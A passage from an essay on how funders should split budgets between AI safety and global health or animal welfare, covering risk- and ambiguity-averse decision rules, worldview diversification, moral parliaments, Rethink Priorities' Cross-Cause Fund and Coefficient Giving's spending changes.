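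The comparison with voting is limited, though, because a voter knows how elections work and which candidate they want to win, while a funder may not know whether its grant will raise or lower the risk. If 100 grants each do slight harm, funding all of them does more harm than funding one.

### Aversion to making no difference

Some funders want to be fairly sure that their own money does some good. Suppose such a funder's alternative to AI safety is saving lives at $5,000 each. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists costs of $3,500 to $5,500 per life, depending on the charity. In 2025, GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes that it expects to save 86,000 lives, also about $5,000 each, although some of that money had other aims. Assume that, at this price, $1 billion is certain to save 200,000 lives. The AI programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving eight billion people, so its expected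 value is 800,000 lives.

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, describes a rule that lets people give less weight to good outcomes they probably won't get. For a gamble with two outcomes, it is:

*value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)*

Here *p* is the probability of the better outcome and *r* is a function that reflects the person's attitude to risk. If *r(p)* is just *p*, the rule gives the expected value. A cautious person might use *p*² instead, so that a 50% chance counts as 25%. If the funder applies this to the difference its grant makes, the AI programme is worth:

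*0.0001² × 8 billion = 80 lives*

Expected value favours AI safety by four to one, and the squaring rule favours health by 2,500 to one.

Squaring the probability is a strong form of caution: a funder who does so would rather save 10 people for certain than take a 9% chance of saving 1,000. Much milder caution can also reverse the choice. If the funder raises the probability to the power 1.15 instead of 2, the AI programme is worth 200,000 lives, the same as health, and any higher power favours health. At 1.15, the funder would need at least a 1.8% chance of saving 1,000 people to give up saving 10 for certain, while someone who maximises expected value would need 1%. This milder adjustment hardly matters in everyday choices, but it cuts the value of a 1 in 10,000 chance by three-quarters.

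*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, since a benevolent person wants the world to be better no matter who improves it. The paper shows that the attitude can lead people to choose an option that is worse for the world on any reasonable view. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the world will be worth 10 or 0. Programme A adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Programme B adds 21 only if the world is at 0, so the world ends up at 10 or 21. Programme B is better, because both programmes give a half chance of 10, but the other half gives 21 under B and 20 under A. A funder who squares the probability of making a difference would still choose A, valuing it at 10 and B at 5.25 (0.5² × 21).

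Greaves and colleagues also show that when many people act on such preferences, they can fail to achieve a goal they share. Suppose 50 funders have $1 billion each, and each could remove ten basis points of risk, ten times as much as in the running example. Together they would eliminate the 5% risk. Under the squaring rule, each grant alone is worth 8,000 lives, less than it would achieve in health, so every funder chooses health. But under the same rule, the joint programme is worth 20 million lives, twice what their $50 billion would achieve in health. Buchak therefore asks whether giving is an individual or a collective enterprise. Funders who see it as collective should evaluate the joint programme rather than their own grant, if they can expect others to do their part.

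None of this proves that it is wrong to want to make a difference, and Greaves and colleagues leave open whether other moral reasons could support it, such as the meaning it may give someone's life. One could also reformulate the attitude, for example by comparing each option with all the others instead of with doing nothing. *Better difference-making views* finds that most of these reformulations could support risky long-termist bets even more strongly than expected value does.

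### Aversion to the worst outcomes

A funder can instead be risk-averse about how the world turns out, regardless of who is responsible. The same squaring rule then favours AI safety. The programme raises humanity's chance of survival from 95% to 95.01%. Squaring these gives 90.25% and about 90.27%, and the unrounded difference, multiplied by eight billion people, is 1.52 million lives. The health programmes save 200,000 people, but those people survive only if there is no catastrophe, so they count as about 180,000 lives under the rule.

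The advantage of AI safety roughly doubles, from a little over four to one to more than eight to one, because the rule gives extra weight to the worst outcome, which the AI programme makes less likely. If these ratios hold at an even split and returns are logarithmic, the right long-termist share rises from about 81% to 89%.

Buchak reaches the same conclusion in general terms. She compares a small certain gain with "existential insurance", which makes a terrible outcome less likely, and an "existential lottery", which makes a wonderful outcome more likely. If all three have the same expected value, a risk-averse person ranks the insurance first, the certain gain second and the lottery third, while a risk-seeking person ranks them in reverse. Neither ranks the certain gain first, so risk aversion about how the world turns out is no reason to prefer bednets to a programme against catastrophe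 with the same expected value. The result assumes that the catastrophe would be far worse than the present, with its poverty and disease.

Extinction may not be the worst outcome, however. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, compares a very long happy future with an equally long miserable one. In his model, the happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the miserable one 1 in 10 million, so preventing extinction raises expected value. But squaring cuts the weight of the happy future to 1 in 10 billion and doubles the weight of the miserable one to 1 in 5 million. The miserable future then counts 2,000 times as much as the happy one, and preventing extinction looks harmful because it makes both more likely.

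Pettigrew doesn't say whether we should accept this conclusion or reject one of the assumptions behind it. A funder who shares the worry could try to make a miserable future less likely instead of giving up on survival. The problem doesn't arise for a funder who counts only people alive now and regards extinction as the worst that could happen to them.

Funders also have to decide whether to use their own attitude to risk, that of the people they want to help, or one that morality requires of everyone. According to *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Buchak has argued that people should be highly risk-avoidant by default when making moral choices, especially those that mainly affect future people. A funder who accepts this and fears extinction most should give more to AI safety.

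### Aversion to poorly known probabilities

Many people avoid bets whose odds they don't know, even when their best guess is favourable. This is called ambiguity aversion, and estimates of AI risk and tractability give it plenty to work on. In one common version, the funder calculates the expected value under each probability it considers plausible, then takes a weighted average of the highest and lowest results:

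*value = α × highest expected value + (1 − α) × lowest expected value*

An α of 0.5 represents neutrality towards ambiguity, and a lower α represents aversion to it. Suppose the funder thinks spending $1 billion on AI safety could have any effect between adding half a basis point of risk and removing 2.5 basis points. The midpoint is a reduction of one basis point, as in the running example. With an α of 0.25, the programme counts as removing only a quarter of a basis point. That is worth 200,000 lives, the same as the health programmes, so with logarithmic returns the right long-termist share falls from about 80% to 50%. With an α of 0.1, the programme counts as worse than doing nothing.

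A funder can dislike both ambiguity and bad outcomes. Buchak shows that the choice between insurance and a certain gain then depends on which dislike is stronger. With the numbers above, squaring the probability of survival lowers the α at which AI safety matches health only slightly, from about 0.25 to 0.21. A funder who strongly distrusts the estimates should therefore still favour health, even if they also worry about the worst outcomes.

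Spreading money across projects can reduce this kind of uncertainty. If two AI safety projects rely on opposing theories of how AI systems learn, evidence against one theory makes the other project more likely to work. The funder may have no idea which theory is right but still know fairly well how likely at least one project is to succeed.

### What Rethink Priorities found

Rethink Priorities scored projects under several attitudes to risk. It modelled two kinds of existential-risk project. The risky kind is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire, but has a higher expected value. The cautious kind is more likely to work but does less good if it succeeds. Rethink Priorities modelled each kind with effects lasting either 10,000 to 100,000 years or 100 to 1,000 years.

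The scores below show value per $1,000 spent, in powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of value, and a score of −1 or lower means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Project | Expected value | Averse to making no difference | Averse to poorly known effects | Averse to worst outcomes | Averse to worst outcomes and ambiguity |
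|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, lasting effects | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Cautious, lasting effects | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky, shorter effects | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Cautious, shorter effects | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four existential-risk projects score worse than doing nothing for a funder who wants to be the one to prevent a catastrophe, because the projects could backfire. Suppose the AI programme in the running example has a 1.1 basis point chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.1 basis point chance of causing one. Its expected value is still 800,000 lives. The squaring rule squares the chance of success, which makes it worth about 97 lives, but roughly doubles the chance of harm, which subtracts 160,000.

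The "poorly known effects" column is for a funder who thinks any reduction in the risk makes a difference, but gives extra weight to pessimistic estimates of that reduction. The cautious projects keep their scores, and only the risky ones turn negative. Such a funder can therefore keep its long-termist share and move the money to the cautious projects.

The scores don't show the boost that Buchak's argument predicts for funders who fear the worst outcomes. The risky project with lasting effects scores four points more than malaria nets under expected value but only three points more under aversion to the worst outcomes, though rounding may exaggerate the drop. The scores aren't directly comparable with Buchak's result because the model's projects can backfire and its bad outcomes include immense suffering among hens and shrimp as well as catastrophe.

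Risk aversion also changes the ranking within near-term giving. A campaign for road safety laws, with about a 24% chance of success, has roughly the same expected value as malaria nets, but low to moderate aversion to having no impact cuts its value relative to nets by at least half. Cage-free campaigns beat malaria nets under almost every rule, so a risk-averse funder who gives substantial weight to animals might move its AI funding to these campaigns rather than to global health. Many of the model's inputs are guesses. The model also ignores diminishing returns, so its results apply only to small amounts of money.

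The organisation's Portfolio Builder, the budgeting tool in Clatterbuck's illustration, does include diminishing returns. In one example, the user is optimistic about health and animal welfare, and pessimistic about existential-risk projects' chances of success but not about their payoff. Maximising expected value puts 100% of the budget into existential risk. Raising probabilities to the power 1.54 cuts that share to zero and splits the money between health and animals. That power is far from extremely cautious, since a funder using it would need only a 5% chance of saving 1,000 people to prefer it to saving 10 for certain.

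Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* reports an equally sharp change in a newer tool, using data from March 2026. A risk-neutral donor who values the far future and gives no weight to animals should put all of a $10 million budget into a biosecurity fund. If the donor distrusts the most optimistic results, all of it should go to GiveWell. This setting gives full weight to results up to the 97.5th percentile, then gradually less, reaching zero at the 99.9th. GiveWell's score barely changes, from 20,024 to 19,796, while the AI fund's falls from about 10³⁰ to −3 × 10³¹.

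The setting removes nearly all the value of projects that rarely succeed. Applied directly to the running example, it would give no weight to a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that the cut-off is a judgement call and that a different one would have changed the results. For its own decisions, Rethink Priorities has said that it will keep calculating expected value but also use risk-averse rules, to find options that do well under several of them.

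### How much news would change a cautious funder's choice

The table below shows how far the estimated risk would have to rise before AI safety matched health for a funder averse to the risk of making no difference. The measure of caution is the smallest chance of saving 1,000 people that the funder would accept in place of saving 10 for certain. The last column assumes that $1 billion still removes 0.2% of the risk and can't backfire.

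| Smallest acceptable chance | Value of removing one basis point | Reduction needed per $1 billion | Risk of catastrophe needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (expected value) | 800,000 lives | 0.25 basis points | 1.25% |
| 1.8% | 200,000 lives | 1 basis point | 5% |
| 3% | 45,000 lives | 3.1 basis points | 16% |
| 5% | 5,700 lives | 10 basis points | 51% |
| 10% (squaring) | 80 lives | 50 basis points | Over 100% |

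A funder at the 3% level who now puts the risk at 5% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, slightly stronger than the warning sign considered earlier. A funder at the 5% level with the same estimate of the risk would need a ratio of about 20. No evidence about how likely catastrophe is could persuade a funder who squares probabilities, because $1 billion would remove only 20 basis points of risk even if catastrophe were certain. That funder would have to learn that $1 billion can remove a tenth of a 5% risk instead of a five-hundredth.

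Even a small chance of backfiring raises these thresholds sharply. If the programme has the 1.1 and 0.1 basis point chances described above, and both grow in proportion to the risk, the funder at the 3% level would need to put the risk at about 75% rather than 16%. Evidence that a project can't do harm may matter more to this funder than evidence that AI is dangerous.

An ambiguity-averse funder may not respond to higher risk. With the range from half a basis point of harm to 2.5 basis points of benefit, a funder with an α of 0.2 would switch to AI safety if the risk rose from 5% to 12.5%. But if α is below one-sixth, the programme's value is negative, and a higher risk makes it more negative because the possible harm grows along with the possible benefit. The same applies to the AI fund under the Donor Compass's sceptical setting. To switch to AI safety, these funders would need a narrower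 range of estimates or a project with less potential for harm.

A risk-averse funder that squares the probability of survival, to give the worst outcomes more weight, already favors AI safety when it estimates the risk at 5%. It would switch to health only if that estimate fell to about 0.6%.

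## Dividing the budget among worldviews

In the running example, the right long-termist share ranges from almost nothing to nearly 100%, depending on how the funder treats future generations and small probabilities. A funder who finds several positions on these questions reasonable could give each a probability and combine them in one calculation, or could divide the money among the positions and have staff spend each part by that position's standard.

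In 2016 Open Philanthropy explained why it divides its money among worldviews, a practice it called worldview diversification. It defined a worldview as a set of beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving and are highly debatable, perhaps impossible to evaluate. These beliefs can be about morality, facts or method, such as how far to trust a speculative calculation. By 2018 it was choosing mainly among long-termist giving, near-term giving that counts only people, and near-term giving that also counts animals.

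### Why use more than one standard

Open Philanthropy began with the case for backing a single worldview. At the time, the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100, and campaigns against cages could do the equivalent for a hen for about one cent. Anyone who values the two years equally should think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, while anyone who thinks hens don't matter should think they do none. A funder who gives the first view only a 1% chance of being right could still conclude that the campaigns do 100 times as much good on average. The same reasoning, with much larger numbers, favours long-termist giving.

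This argument requires a common unit of value, and the choice of unit can decide the result. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 90% chance that preventing extinction matters only for the sake of people now alive, and a 10% chance that future generations make it a trillion times more important. If the funder measures value in present lives, preventing extinction is on average 100 billion times as important as the near-term view implies. If the funder instead holds the value of preventing extinction fixed, present lives are worth on average nine-tenths of what the near-term view implies, so preventing extinction is only about 1.1 times as important as it is on that view. In the running example, the first method makes health irrelevant, while the second raises AI safety's advantage over health from 3.2 to about 3.6.

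Both methods use the same probabilities. Open Philanthropy gave a similar example in 2018 involving chickens and people. It found one method more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing between them.

A single calculation may also beg the question by relying on the method in dispute. Some people favour near-term giving because they distrust explicit calculations about the distant future. If a funder represents that distrust as a 99% chance that the calculation is worthless, long-termist giving still comes out far ahead when its calculated benefit is a trillion times larger.

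Diminishing returns give a reason to diversify even for someone who accepts a common unit. Open Philanthropy guessed that in fields such as AI safety, giving ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. If a funder is choosing among ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget would do five units of good under the best and one under each of the others, an even split would do 14 units and giving everything to the best would do ten. With these returns, concentration beats an even split only if the best worldview does more than nine times as much good as each of the others with the same money. Open Philanthropy accepted that the argument fails if one worldview offers opportunities that are orders of magnitude better.

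Open Philanthropy also wanted to take unusually good opportunities under any worldview it found plausible. In its 2018 example, a dollar spent on cage-free campaigns does as much good as improving five years of human life, while a dollar spent on ordinary health grants improves only 1/500 of a year. A funder finds a $1 million treatment programme for a rare disease that would improve two million years of human life. The programme is 1,000 times as good per dollar as the usual health grant but less than half as good as the campaigns. A funder who compared all grants on a single scale would reject it, but Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it.

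The remaining reasons for dividing the budget are practical. A funder that gave only to long-termist causes would rarely find out whether its grants had worked, so it would struggle to learn from them or build a track record. A funder with staff in several fields can expand quickly in any of them when its views change, and can advise donors who don't share its best guess. These are good reasons to keep a serious programme in each field, but they are little help in deciding how large each programme should be.

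### The allocation Open Philanthropy expected in 2018

In a 2018 post, Open Philanthropy said it expected to recommend allocating at least half of all available capital to long-termist giving. The post expressed doubt about the moral theory most favourable to this giving, but argued that the opportunities were strikingly good, that other philanthropists neglected them, and that the stakes would be enormous if the theory was right.

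About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", meaning giving that clearly helps people in need and doesn't rest on exotic claims. In practice this meant GiveWell's recommendations. The 10% was a minimum, so the organisation would add money only if its other budgets gave such charities less than that. Half of the 10% would be a fixed share of each year's giving, and staff could spend the other half whenever it would do the most good. This method led to a recommendation of $75 million for GiveWell's top charities for 2017.

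Open Philanthropy also planned to spend at least $50 million a year each on policy and on scientific research, mainly to build expertise. It expected to budget a substantial amount for farm animals but hadn't decided how much. Staff would write down how much weight they gave each worldview and discuss their differences, and the donors behind Good Ventures would make the final decision.

### What news about AI does to a divided budget

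If a funder sets its budgets only by how plausible it finds each moral view, news that AI is more dangerous does not change the long-termist share, because it is not evidence that future generations matter more. The funder can still move money within the long-termist budget, for example from pandemics to AI. Staff with a near-term budget might also fund AI safety to protect people alive today.

A funder can mix the two approaches, as Open Philanthropy expected to do. It would give more to worldviews with more at stake, but less than a common calculation would give them. In the table below, the funder finds the two sides equally plausible, and the value of AI safety per dollar then doubles. The common calculation uses the running example with logarithmic returns.

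| How the funder sets the long-termist share | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Even split by moral plausibility | 50% | 50% |
| Average of the even split and the common calculation | 63% | 68% |
| Common calculation alone | 76% | 86% |

The split can also change with new evidence, because worldviews are partly about facts. Suppose a funder gives a 60% chance to the moral claim that future generations matter greatly and a 50% chance to the factual claim that donations can predictably help them. If the funder sets the long-termist share equal to the chance that both claims are true, the share is 30%. Good evidence that safety research works might raise the second probability to 70% and the share to 42%. Evidence that shows only that the risk is higher would change neither probability.

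Some people resist long-termist giving because they believe speculation about the distant future has a poor record. AI progress that matched old warnings would be weak evidence against that belief, since forecasting a technology a decade ahead is much easier than forecasting its effects over a million years.

Even if the split of the funder's capital is fixed, the split of its yearly giving can change a lot. Under the 2018 plan, each budget would have its own standard for deciding whether to spend now or save. Suppose a funder has $10 billion, gives half to each side and plans to spend it over 20 years, so each side gives $250 million a year. If dangerous AI now seems likely within five years, the long-termist staff might spend their $5 billion in that time, or $1 billion a year. The long-termist share of annual giving would then rise from 50% to 80% for five years and fall to zero afterward.

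### A trade between two budgets

If money is worth more to one worldview now and to another later, both can gain from a trade. Open Philanthropy sketched such a deal in 2018. Long-termist budgets would get more than planned if the risk of permanent civilisational collapse within 100 years seemed to rise above one agreed level, and near-term budgets would get more if it seemed to fall below another. Open Philanthropy didn't suggest figures for these levels, so those in the following example are invented.

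A funder gives $500 million a year each to its long-termist staff and its near-term staff. New evidence suggests that this year is critical for AI safety, and the long-termist staff would give up $3 of their budget in five years to have one more dollar now. The near-term staff can buy a year of healthy life for $100 today and expect to pay $120 in five years. They lend the long-termist staff $200 million in return for $300 million in five years, and they think there is a 10% chance that they will never be repaid.

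The near-term staff give up two million life-years now and get back $270 million on average, enough to buy 2.25 million life-years at the later price. They would have accepted any promise above about $267 million, and the long-termist staff would have offered up to $600 million, so a wide range of promises would have been acceptable to both.

The long-termist share rises from 50% to 70% this year, then falls to 20% in the year of repayment. The average over the two years is 45%, so the news that AI safety is urgent has slightly reduced the long-termist share overall.

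The promise to repay is weak because one funder controls both budgets, nobody can legally enforce the promise, and in five years the long-termist staff may well say that AI is more urgent than ever. The funder can make repayment more likely by fixing the amount and date now and publicly pledging the money to a health charity. The charity would then hire people and plan programmes around the pledge, so breaking it would hurt the charity and embarrass the funder. This protects the near-term budget if the funder changes its mind, but not if a catastrophe leaves nobody to repay. The 10% should account for that possibility.

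A deal that depends on the level of risk needs more care. The long-termist staff would gain from a high estimate, so someone else should make that estimate. It would also be better to base the deal on how much risk the next $1 billion could remove, rather than on the level of risk alone.

Open Philanthropy also considered following hypothetical deals, which it called fairness agreements. If the two sides had negotiated before anyone knew which global risks existed, they might have agreed that long-termist giving should get more if those risks turned out to be unusually large and neglected. The funder would then act as though they had made that deal. Open Philanthropy had used a similar idea in 2016, when it imagined people with different values negotiating before they knew who would be rich. They might agree that anyone who ended up with vastly more money than the rest would support everyone's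 causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On Open Philanthropy's assumptions, the rich person's own cause would lose only half of what it could have achieved, and the others would gain far more.

Fairness agreements are easier to abuse because they let news about AI change the split without any repayment. The near-term side gets compensation only in a world that turns out safer than expected, and nobody can check what the imaginary negotiators would have agreed to.

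### Moral parliaments

A moral parliament extends this idea to the whole budget. The funder imagines giving each moral view delegates in proportion to how plausible the funder finds it, then divides the money as the delegates would by bargaining or voting. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* favours bargaining, because one extreme view can gain control of the budget under a simple majority vote.

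The best-known rule is Nash bargaining, after the mathematician John Nash. If each side cares only about its own cause and gets nothing without a deal, the rule picks the split that maximises:

*(good done by long-termist money)ᵖ × (good done by near-term money)¹⁻ᵖ*

Here *p* is the long-termist delegates' share of the seats. If the good done is proportional to the money spent, the best long-termist share of the budget is *p*. Doubling the value of AI safety multiplies the whole expression by 2ᵖ at every split, so the best split doesn't change. Because the split doesn't depend on how large each side thinks the stakes are, the rule needs no common unit, and news that raises the stakes for one side alone has no effect.

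Bargaining does respond to news that matters to both sides. If the near-term delegates learn that AI threatens people now alive, they may want to fund AI safety too, which would then get more than *p*. Delegates can also agree on compromises. Suppose a pandemic programme does 80% as much good as the best long-termist grant by the long-term delegates' standard, and 80% as much as the best health grant by the near-term delegates' standard. If returns are constant and seats are equal, funding only this programme gives each side 80% of what it could achieve with the whole budget, while an even split between their favourites gives each side 50%.

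Voting can be more erratic. If long-termists hold 45% of the seats, animal advocates 40% and supporters of global health 15%, no group has a majority. News about AI that persuaded only the health delegates could then redirect the whole budget.

### The Cross-Cause Fund and Donor Compass

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a model of this kind to divide real donations. The fund passes the money to eight others, which work on global health, animal welfare, AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons. Its first distribution was more than $700,000, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*.

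At launch, the model scored each fund under 14 worldviews that differed in the moral weight of animals, how much later benefits count, attitudes to risk and the effect of AI on other causes. Rethink Priorities also simulated a range of possible results for each fund and estimated how quickly its returns would diminish. The model then distributed an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, repeated this under nine methods of combining the worldviews, and took a weighted average. The recommended allocation at launch gave 46% to animal welfare and divided the rest between global health and catastrophic risks.

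Donor Compass, a companion tool, lets donors enter their own assumptions. Rethink Priorities' published examples show how much the method of combining worldviews can matter. The sceptical donors in the table discount the most optimistic results.

| Worldviews and their weights | Method | Budget | Recommended split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sceptical, 20% long-termist | Each worldview controls its share | $10 million | 80% GiveWell, 20% biosecurity |
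| 80% sceptical, 20% long-termist | One weighted average score | $10 million | 100% biosecurity |
| 30% sceptical, 70% long-termist | Each worldview controls its share | $100 million | 40% biosecurity, 30% nuclear, 30% GiveWell |
| 45% long-termist, 40% animal welfare, 15% sceptical | Each worldview controls its share | $100 million | 40% animals, 27% biosecurity, 18% nuclear, 15% GiveWell |

In the second row, the long-termist worldview has only a fifth of the weight, but its scores are around 10³¹ and GiveWell's are around 10⁴, so averaging gives long-termist causes the whole budget.

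The AI fund gets nothing in any of these examples. Under the long-termist worldview, its score is about a tenth of the biosecurity fund's, so news that doubled its score would not change the first two rows. News that multiplied it by 11 would put the AI fund ahead of biosecurity, but in the first row only the long-termists' $2 million would move to AI, and GiveWell would keep its $8 million.

News about AI could also affect the launch model by changing its discount on every fund that doesn't work on AI risk. The discount, 40% by default, reflected the chance that an AI catastrophe, or a world transformed by AI, would make other work pointless. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, said he chose the 40% after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies, and that he had no rigorous model for it.

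One commenter, Chris Leong, doubted that 46% for ordinary animal welfare work made sense given the pace of AI progress. Davis replied that raising the discount to 90% would send little more to AI and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work. The Donor Compass scores suggest why AI would gain so little. Even after a 90% discount, the biosecurity fund's long-termist score is just ahead of the AI fund's. The sceptical worldview gives the AI fund a negative score, so GiveWell scores higher under that worldview however large its discount.

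Rethink Priorities has since replaced the discount with a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI is likely to make the fund's work more effective. A vaccine programme that AI might speed up can therefore get a higher multiplier than a campaign that AI might make obsolete. Rethink Priorities also models the chance of extinction separately and now uses six methods of combining worldviews instead of nine.

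The allocation is more sensitive to other inputs. Rethink Priorities says that small changes in how it divides extinction risk among AI, biology and nuclear weapons can shift significant portions of the money, so it has less confidence in the split among the catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest of the allocation. Giving benefits more than 500 years away any weight meaningfully above zero can also make a catastrophic-risk fund's score enormous. Five of the launch model's 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total weight, ignored everything after 100 years. The model also largely assumed that the time of perils hypothesis is true.

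Rethink Priorities was still preparing a full sensitivity analysis in November 2026, so donors can't yet tell how much ordinary news about AI would change the recommended allocation. Davis's test with the discount suggests the change would be small, but he varied only one input.

Another commenter, Nick Laing, worried that the researchers' backgrounds leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks, which could bias a model that needs perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions. Davis disputed that description of the team and asked critics to point to specific assumptions, since the fund publishes them. Publishing assumptions makes individual errors easier to find, but it helps less when many defensible choices each add a little bias. Davis agreed that rival models from other groups would be useful.

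### Whether a divided budget can be justified

When a funder divides its budget, the next dollar can do much more good in one part than in another. If the common calculation in the running example is right, the best long-termist share is 76%, and an even split does only as much good as the best split of a budget 13% smaller. The loss is limited, since an even split always does at least as much good as giving half the budget to the better cause and nothing to the other. Someone convinced that long-termist giving is a million times better will still think it terrible to lose half of its potential, but that judgment relies on the common unit that the funder doubts.

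The percentages are harder to defend. Open Philanthropy thought that giving straightforward charity less than 1% was clearly too little and more than 50% clearly too much. Even an equal split depends on how the funder counts worldviews. With one long-termist worldview and two near-term ones, long-termism gets a third. If the funder also separates long-termists who count animals from those who don't, its share rises to half, although nobody's beliefs have changed. Open Philanthropy treated those two groups as almost the same because they would fund much the same work, which is sensible but also a judgement.

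Rethink Priorities concedes that many nearby allocations are probably as defensible as its own, but argues that a fund still has to decide where each dollar goes. That is fair, since a single calculation also requires arbitrary choices, such as the moral weight of a chicken. Rethink Priorities also rejects permanently fixed shares, because the best split changes with the size of the budget.

A strict split could also keep a funder from acting on decisive evidence. If an extra $600 million this year would almost certainly prevent an AI catastrophe, a long-termist team with $500 million should be able to get more. The near-term staff would probably contribute, because the people they want to help would die too. It is harder when the evidence matters only for the distant future, such as a chance to stop a few people from using AI to gain permanent power without killing anyone. Trades and the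 principle of funding exceptional opportunities both allow some money to move between teams.

But each exception requires the funder to judge that one side gains more from the opportunity than the other loses. If the funder makes that judgement for every grant, it is again making a single calculation, with all the problems of a common unit. In 2018, Open Philanthropy planned to keep budgets fairly stable, revisit them periodically and spread large changes over several years. This suits evidence that builds up slowly. If AI systems become dangerous within a year or two, a response phased in over several years will be too late. The funder therefore needs to decide in advance which evidence would justify moving money at once.

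## What funders did as their view of AI changed

Coefficient Giving is the best-documented case of a large funder changing its mind about AI. In 2018, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it expected to put at least half of its capital into long-termist giving. Its AI budget has grown about sixfold since 2024, but it also announced an almost sixfold increase in its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's programmes, partly because of AI.

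A change in a funder's view of AI can affect the share it gives to long-termist causes, how fast it spends, and how much it has to spend. These effects can hide one another. For example, a funder that comes to think powerful AI is near may spend both its AI money and its health money faster, leaving the long-termist share of its yearly giving unchanged.

### The growth of the AI budget

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving published its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), along with its biosecurity grants.

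| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to the AI portfolio, about as much as in all of 2025. This was faster than it had planned. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because staff would be spending time creating new organisations.

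Berger spent most of his career at Coefficient Giving on global health. In his annual letter, he says he was glad that colleagues worked on AI but doubted that the work was as important or tractable as they thought. He began each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and each year it didn't. People who expected AGI soon had made better predictions than he had, and by early 2026 he saw continued fast progress as the default. He adds in a footnote that extrapolating like this is also how bubbles form.

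The Hugging Face break-in that July seems to have strengthened this view. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a safety group that Coefficient helped start, to help analyse what its agents had done. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Berger thought the early bets on AI had turned out well and that his colleagues' old predictions were coming true.

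Most of this evidence is about how soon powerful AI will arrive. For a funder already nearly certain that AGI will come by 2100, an earlier date hardly changes the risk this century, unless faster progress is itself more dangerous, but it leaves the funder less time to spend its money usefully. Berger needed separate evidence to address his doubts about tractability, and he found some when better models made experimental safety research more productive.

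The September post gives similar reasons for urgency. The head of the AI and biosecurity work had shortened their timelines because of rapid progress, AI systems that write code, AI companies' revenue and their own daily use of AI. They also expected new donors and wanted organisations to be ready for them. The post gives no probability of catastrophe, so outsiders can't compare the budget with one. The Future Fund's published thresholds would have allowed that comparison.

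### The increase for global health

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. According to GiveWell, Coefficient Giving expected this to be a little over 10% of its giving that year, which implies a planned total of at most $1.75 billion. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised the amount to $1 billion. It listed its reasons for speeding up in the announcement, starting with the most important.

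It expected much more money for global health in the coming years, both from Good Ventures, its main funder, and from others. Because returns diminish, a dollar does more good in a year when less is being spent. If funders spend $1 billion on a set of health programmes this year and $3 billion in two years' time, an extra dollar would do about 50% more good now than then, assuming that returns diminish at the rate Open Philanthropy once used for GiveWell (a *k* of 0.375). Grantees also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions before they can use larger sums.

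The second reason was that AI might transform the world within years. If the transition went safely, the world could become so much richer that it needed far less aid. Berger and Otis Reid, who runs the health and wellbeing work, have different timelines, and the announcement calls the implications for that work "more nuanced". But it says that a higher chance of transformative AI and an earlier arrival are both reasons to spend a fixed amount of health money faster.

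Third, Good Ventures had long preferred to spend faster, and the prospect of more money made Coefficient Giving readier to defer to it.

The order had changed by November, when Coefficient Giving promised GiveWell another $3.5 billion, with $1.5 billion for its core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. Reid wrote that the main cause was that Good Ventures' founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, wanted to spend faster. His reasons for this were the expected money and grantees' need for time. He did not list AI timelines, although he described the reasoning as largely the same as in July. The $3.5 billion is probably weak evidence of what Coefficient Giving believes about AI.

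Coefficient Giving also had practical reasons to favour GiveWell over other health grants. It can give GiveWell a large sum with little staff time, and delivering nets or vaccines is easier to expand than advocacy or research. The shortage of grantmakers that limits AI safety funding therefore hardly affects this part of the budget.

As part of the July increase, Coefficient Giving lowered its funding bar for health to the level it had used in 2022 and 2023. A grant now has to save a year of healthy life for $100 rather than about $50. In the running example, this lowers the break-even probability from 3.1% to 1.6% without any new evidence about how dangerous AI is. Some of AI safety's gain relative to health will disappear if the same windfall also funds the best AI safety projects.

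### Why nearer AI can mean faster spending on health

Coefficient Giving discusses timelines only in terms of a safe transition, but health money still unspent when a catastrophe happened would also save nobody. People therefore have a reason to buy bednets sooner whether they expect AI to end poverty or to kill everyone.

The effect can be large. Suppose returns are logarithmic, and let *d* be the rate at which the funder discounts later spending for reasons unrelated to AI. Let *h* be the chance each year that AI makes the remaining money useless. The best fraction of the pot to spend each year is then:

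*fraction to spend = 1 − (1 − d) × (1 − h)*

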